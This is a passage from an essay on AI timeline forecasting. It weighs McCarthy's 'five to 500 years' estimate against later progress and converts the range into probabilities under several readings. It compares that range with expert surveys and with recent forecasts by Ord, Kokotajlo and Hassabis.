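The case against McCarthy is that bigger neural networks did much of what he said they would not do. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 from the year before but more than a hundred times as many adjustable parameters, and it could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples in its instructions. Both models were trained to predict the next word, which means choosing one item from a fixed list. In form, this is the same kind of sorting into classes that McCarthy considered too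 limited, yet with enough text and a large enough network it produced programs that can explain, for example, why nobody should mention a surprise birthday present.

In McCarthy's defence, developers did more than enlarge the networks of 2004. He had written that neural networks would need a more general approach, and two later changes arguably provided one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the design used for GPT-3. Earlier language networks mostly processed a text one word at a time and tended to lose information from its beginning. A transformer can relate each word directly to the others, and it can process a whole passage at once during training, which makes very large networks practical. OpenAI then trained o1 by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reasoning that led to good answers.

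This defence fails if every improvement counts as a fundamental idea, because almost any success in AI will involve something new, and no result could then have proved McCarthy wrong. The transformer was very useful engineering, but it built on "attention" methods that researchers were already using in translation programs, and it is hard to see it as the work of an Einstein. It also didn't explain how common sense works, which is what McCarthy had hoped a breakthrough would do. On balance, McCarthy's "No" on his slide seems to have been a mistake about how much size could achieve, though he seems to have been right that some new ideas were needed.

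McCarthy's claim about dates has held up better, at least for the years before the transformer. Nobody in 2004 had a sound basis for predicting that such a design would appear in 2017. Kurzweil's window of 2020 to 2050 now looks reasonable, but he expected the software to come from a detailed map of the brain, and the developers of language models didn't use one.

Forecasting became somewhat easier once the design existed. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A company could then estimate how well a model would predict text before paying to train it, the kind of planning McCarthy had thought impossible for work towards general intelligence. But the company could not tell from the curve which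 abilities would come with better text prediction, or whether the model would be able to do a freelancer's job.

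## What the range says when it is turned into probabilities

McCarthy never attached probabilities to the range. He gave a central guess of 40 years in 1977, doubted in 2002 that it would take 500 years, and was inclined in 2007 to bet on this century. Anyone who wanted to use the range as a forecast had to decide how likely each part was. The clearest attempt to do this is the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, a web application that used a person's beliefs about technology to calculate when AI was likely to arrive. Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and five colleagues developed most of it in the summer of 2008. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced its release on 12 December 2009.

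*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) criticized the best-known futurists for each considering only one scenario, and Kurzweil for giving ranges of dates without saying how likely they were. Users of the application it describes had to enter a probability distribution for each of several questions, such as how long Moore's law would last, and the program combined the answers. Each question came with a list of experts' views, and users could click a button to load a distribution based on the makers' interpretation of a view.

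McCarthy's 2002 remark appeared with the question of when someone would build human-level AI without copying the brain in detail. The makers took it to mean that "we should have wide confidence bounds, but not too wide". The button for his estimate entered a mean of 2.30 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

These figures are logarithms. According to The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, years are counted from 1950 and most answers use a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the number of years. The base must be 10, since natural logarithms would put McCarthy's median in 1960. The entry for the philosopher Nick Bostrom fits this reading. He had given superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, less than a 50% chance by 2033, and his figures of 2.0 and 0.2 give 34%.

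On this scale, McCarthy's median is about 200 years after 1950, or 2150, and his 80% interval runs from 2061 to 2310. The chance of human-level AI is just under 2% by 2026 and 0.3% by 2007, when the five years in his remark ran out, so the makers gave the near end of his range almost no weight. They also gave only a 27% chance of arrival by 2100, which doesn't fit his bet on this century. However, they were interpreting the 2002 remark and may not have known about the bet.

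The next button on the page loaded Moravec's prediction of fully intelligent robots before 2050, with a median of 2040, but mislabelled it as McCarthy's. A user who clicked both buttons would have seen two predictions under McCarthy's name, with medians 110 years apart.

The Uncertain Future advised users to widen their distributions because people tend to be overconfident. It also warned them that their guesses will shift towards a number they have just seen, and McCarthy's button could easily have had that effect.

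### Other ways to spread the probability

The table compares the application's version with three other readings of the range. These three are illustrations, not McCarthy's own readings, and all count from 1977.

| Reading of "five to 500 years" | Median date | Chance by 2026 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Uncertain Future | 2150 | 2% | 27% |
| Even spread | 2229 | 9% | 24% |
| Constant rate | 2079 | 28% | 57% |
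| Log-uniform | 2027 | 50% | 70% |

An even spread gives human-level AI the same chance of arriving in each year from 1982 to 2477. This puts about four-fifths of the probability more than a century away, so the spread is less neutral than it may look. It also gives human-level AI only a 7% chance of arriving within 40 years, McCarthy's central guess, so he is very unlikely to have meant an even spread.

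A log-uniform distribution gives equal chance to equal ratios of time, so 5 to 50 years is as likely as 50 to 500. The median is 50 years, fairly close to McCarthy's 40. The distribution also fits his later bet. If the years are counted from 2007, it gives about a 64% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2100, compared with 18% for the even spread.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from the 2006 Dartmouth anniversary conference, which asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The poll's standard may be stricter than McCarthy's definition of human-level AI, but the result still suggests that he was more hopeful than many of his colleagues.

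### Thirty years of the same answer

In 2007, McCarthy still put human-level AI five to 500 years away, as he had in 1977, rather than lowering the far end to 470. This can be coherent if human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year, however long people have already waited. Similarly, someone rolling a die until it lands on six can expect to need six more rolls, no matter how many they have already made.

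In such a constant-rate model, the chance of waiting longer than *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average wait. If *m* is 147 years, there is a 3.3% chance that human-level AI arrives within five years and a 3.3% chance that it takes more than 500. The range of five to 500 years then has a 93% chance of containing the arrival date, whenever someone states it. The model also gives an 82% chance of thirty years passing without success.

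More than one rate fits the range, however. An average wait of 58 years, which would make McCarthy's 40 years the median, gives a 92% probability that human-level AI arrives in five to 500 years. This rate fits his words about as well as the other, whose median is 102 years.

The model fits only part of what McCarthy believed. If AI lacks only one Einstein, the idea might come in any year, and a constant rate is a reasonable description. But he thought AI was more likely to resemble genetics, and in that case the chance of success should rise as work accumulates.

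The log-uniform reading is harder to justify repeating. Suppose a forecaster adopted it in 1977 and learned nothing in the next thirty years except that human-level AI had not arrived. Ruling out those years would move the median to about 2099. To restate the full range in 2007, with a median of 2057, the forecaster would need some good news about AI, and McCarthy had little for Nilsson that year. He may have kept using a phrase he liked without doing this arithmetic.

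The main objection to the constant-rate defence is that a forecaster who is unsure of the rate should revise it in light of evidence, including the time that passes without human-level AI. If average waits of 50 and 250 years seem equally likely at first, thirty years without human-level AI should reduce the probability of the 50-year average from 50% to 38%. Visible progress should raise that probability. The two effects might cancel out, and McCarthy did think progress was slow, so he could defensibly keep the same range until 2007.

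A yearly chance of one in 147 would be much harder to defend now. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, within the same ten days of November as proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. Mathematics is very different from housework, and people still set the agenda, but a forecaster who didn't raise the estimate after seeing these results would be ignoring the evidence.

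### Scoring the range

Forecasters seem to have made little other use of the remark. Muehlhauser discussed it when asking whether any early AI scientists had been sceptical about rapid progress. He thought McCarthy might have been, depending on how early McCarthy began saying it and "how he was allocating his probability mass across that vast range". That is the right question, but only a little of the answer can be found in McCarthy's published remarks.

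The range is also missing from the main collection of old forecasts, which contractors assembled for MIRI. Muehlhauser found only three predictions in it made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power. He suspected that the compilers had found mostly predictions known in their own social circle. The range would also have been hard to record in the usual format for such collections, which is a single median date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced each of 95 predictions this way. For McCarthy's 1977 statement, the median could be 2027 or 2229, depending on how the person entering it spread the probability across the range.

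The range is nearly impossible to score. The 1977 statement would have been wrong if human-level AI had arrived before 1982, but since it didn't, nobody can prove the statement wrong until 2477. Even then, one miss would mean little, because McCarthy never said how often he expected such ranges to fail.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom got more checkable answers by asking researchers when the chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers from 170 respondents were 2022, 2040 and 2075. About a third of the respondents thought that completely unknown methods might be among the most important contributors to creating such machines. McCarthy refused to give a date for much the same reason, but this view doesn't seem to have affected the respondents' dates much, since Müller and Bostrom found no relevant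 correlation between the methods people chose and the dates they gave.

Such answers can be checked before human-level AI arrives if a survey also covers smaller milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of 352 experts by the researcher Katja Grace. AI had reached all but one of the milestones that the experts had been 90% sure it would reach by the time of the article. The exception was beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*.

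Probabilities can give a false impression of precision, though. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

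Expert forecasters can also be precise and badly wrong. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. AI won gold in July 2025. Failures like this support McCarthy's caution. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) also support it. They examined five famous AI predictions, including the Dartmouth proposal, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and should allow for more uncertainty.

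McCarthy could have stated a probability without claiming to know the date. The Uncertain Future gives the example of a pedestrian who looks left and right for cars but never looks up for falling anvils. The pedestrian has no statistics on anvils but still acts as if cars were more likely. Similarly, McCarthy was inclined to bet on human-level AI arriving this century, so he must have thought it more likely than not, and he could have said whether he meant 55% or 90%.

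In a companion report, Muehlhauser (2016) thought that only very wide intervals were appropriate, and gave 10 to 120 years as his own 70% interval, which he called "unstable and uncertain". He also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable and anything later seems overconfident. McCarthy's central guess of 40 years fits that pattern, but his range, to its credit, extends beyond 10 to 50 years in both directions.

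### Planning with the range

The philosopher Toby Ord made a fuller case for wide ranges in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He forecasts when there will be AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong aims. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval is three to 100 years. Ord doesn't cite McCarthy, and he argues mainly from disagreement among well-informed forecasters, whereas McCarthy argued from missing ideas.

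Ord also points out that single dates misrepresent what forecasters believe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly all mental work, but he gives only a 27% chance that this will happen by then. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Even a very wide range can guide a decision if it has probabilities attached. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a significant effect, and that there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time. A book is therefore still worth about 80% of what it would be worth without that risk. McCarthy's range doesn't allow this calculation because it has no probabilities. A writer who took "five years" as a firm minimum wouldn't reduce the book's estimated value at all.

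A bare range can also give people an excuse to pick whichever date suits them. Ord expects some government ministers to do this when they hear that the experts are uncertain. He compares them with a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has admitted to a similar mistake. In 2009 he said that superhuman AI might plausibly take thousands of years and that his "uncertainty was in the exponent". In *On being wrong about AI*, written in 2023, he still knew of no principle that would have let him predict what happened. He thought his error was to demand proof only from people who expected dramatic change, which in practice turned his ignorance into a guess that things would stay much the same.

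This criticism applies less to McCarthy because he always put the five years first. His range avoided false precision and allowed for early arrival, which Aaronson's "thousands of years" did not. But it was easy for other people to leave out the low end, as the *New York Times* story did in 1977 and *The Uncertain Future* did three decades later. A probability for the next ten years, even a rough one, would have been harder to leave out.

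Early arrival may deserve more attention than its probability alone suggests. In the online discussion of Ord's essay, *broad timelines*, one commenter accepted the wide distribution but argued that most people should still concentrate on the early years, because work has more effect if AI comes soon and preparations for an early arrival usually remain useful if it comes late. When asked there how to explain all this to friends who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This answer is hardly longer than McCarthy's and gives some idea of the odds.

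Forecasts published in 2026 still vary a good deal, partly because they are for different milestones. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). At the longer end, the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, according to Forethought.

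Some forecasters still give ranges longer than a century. For superintelligence, *broad timelines* gives Kokotajlo's 80% interval as 2027 to 2195 and that of his fellow forecaster Eli Lifland as 2028 to 2165. The near end of McCarthy's range is now harder to defend than the far end. A forecast of "five to 500 years" made in December 2026 would exclude the dates that Hassabis expects, because they would be less than five years away.
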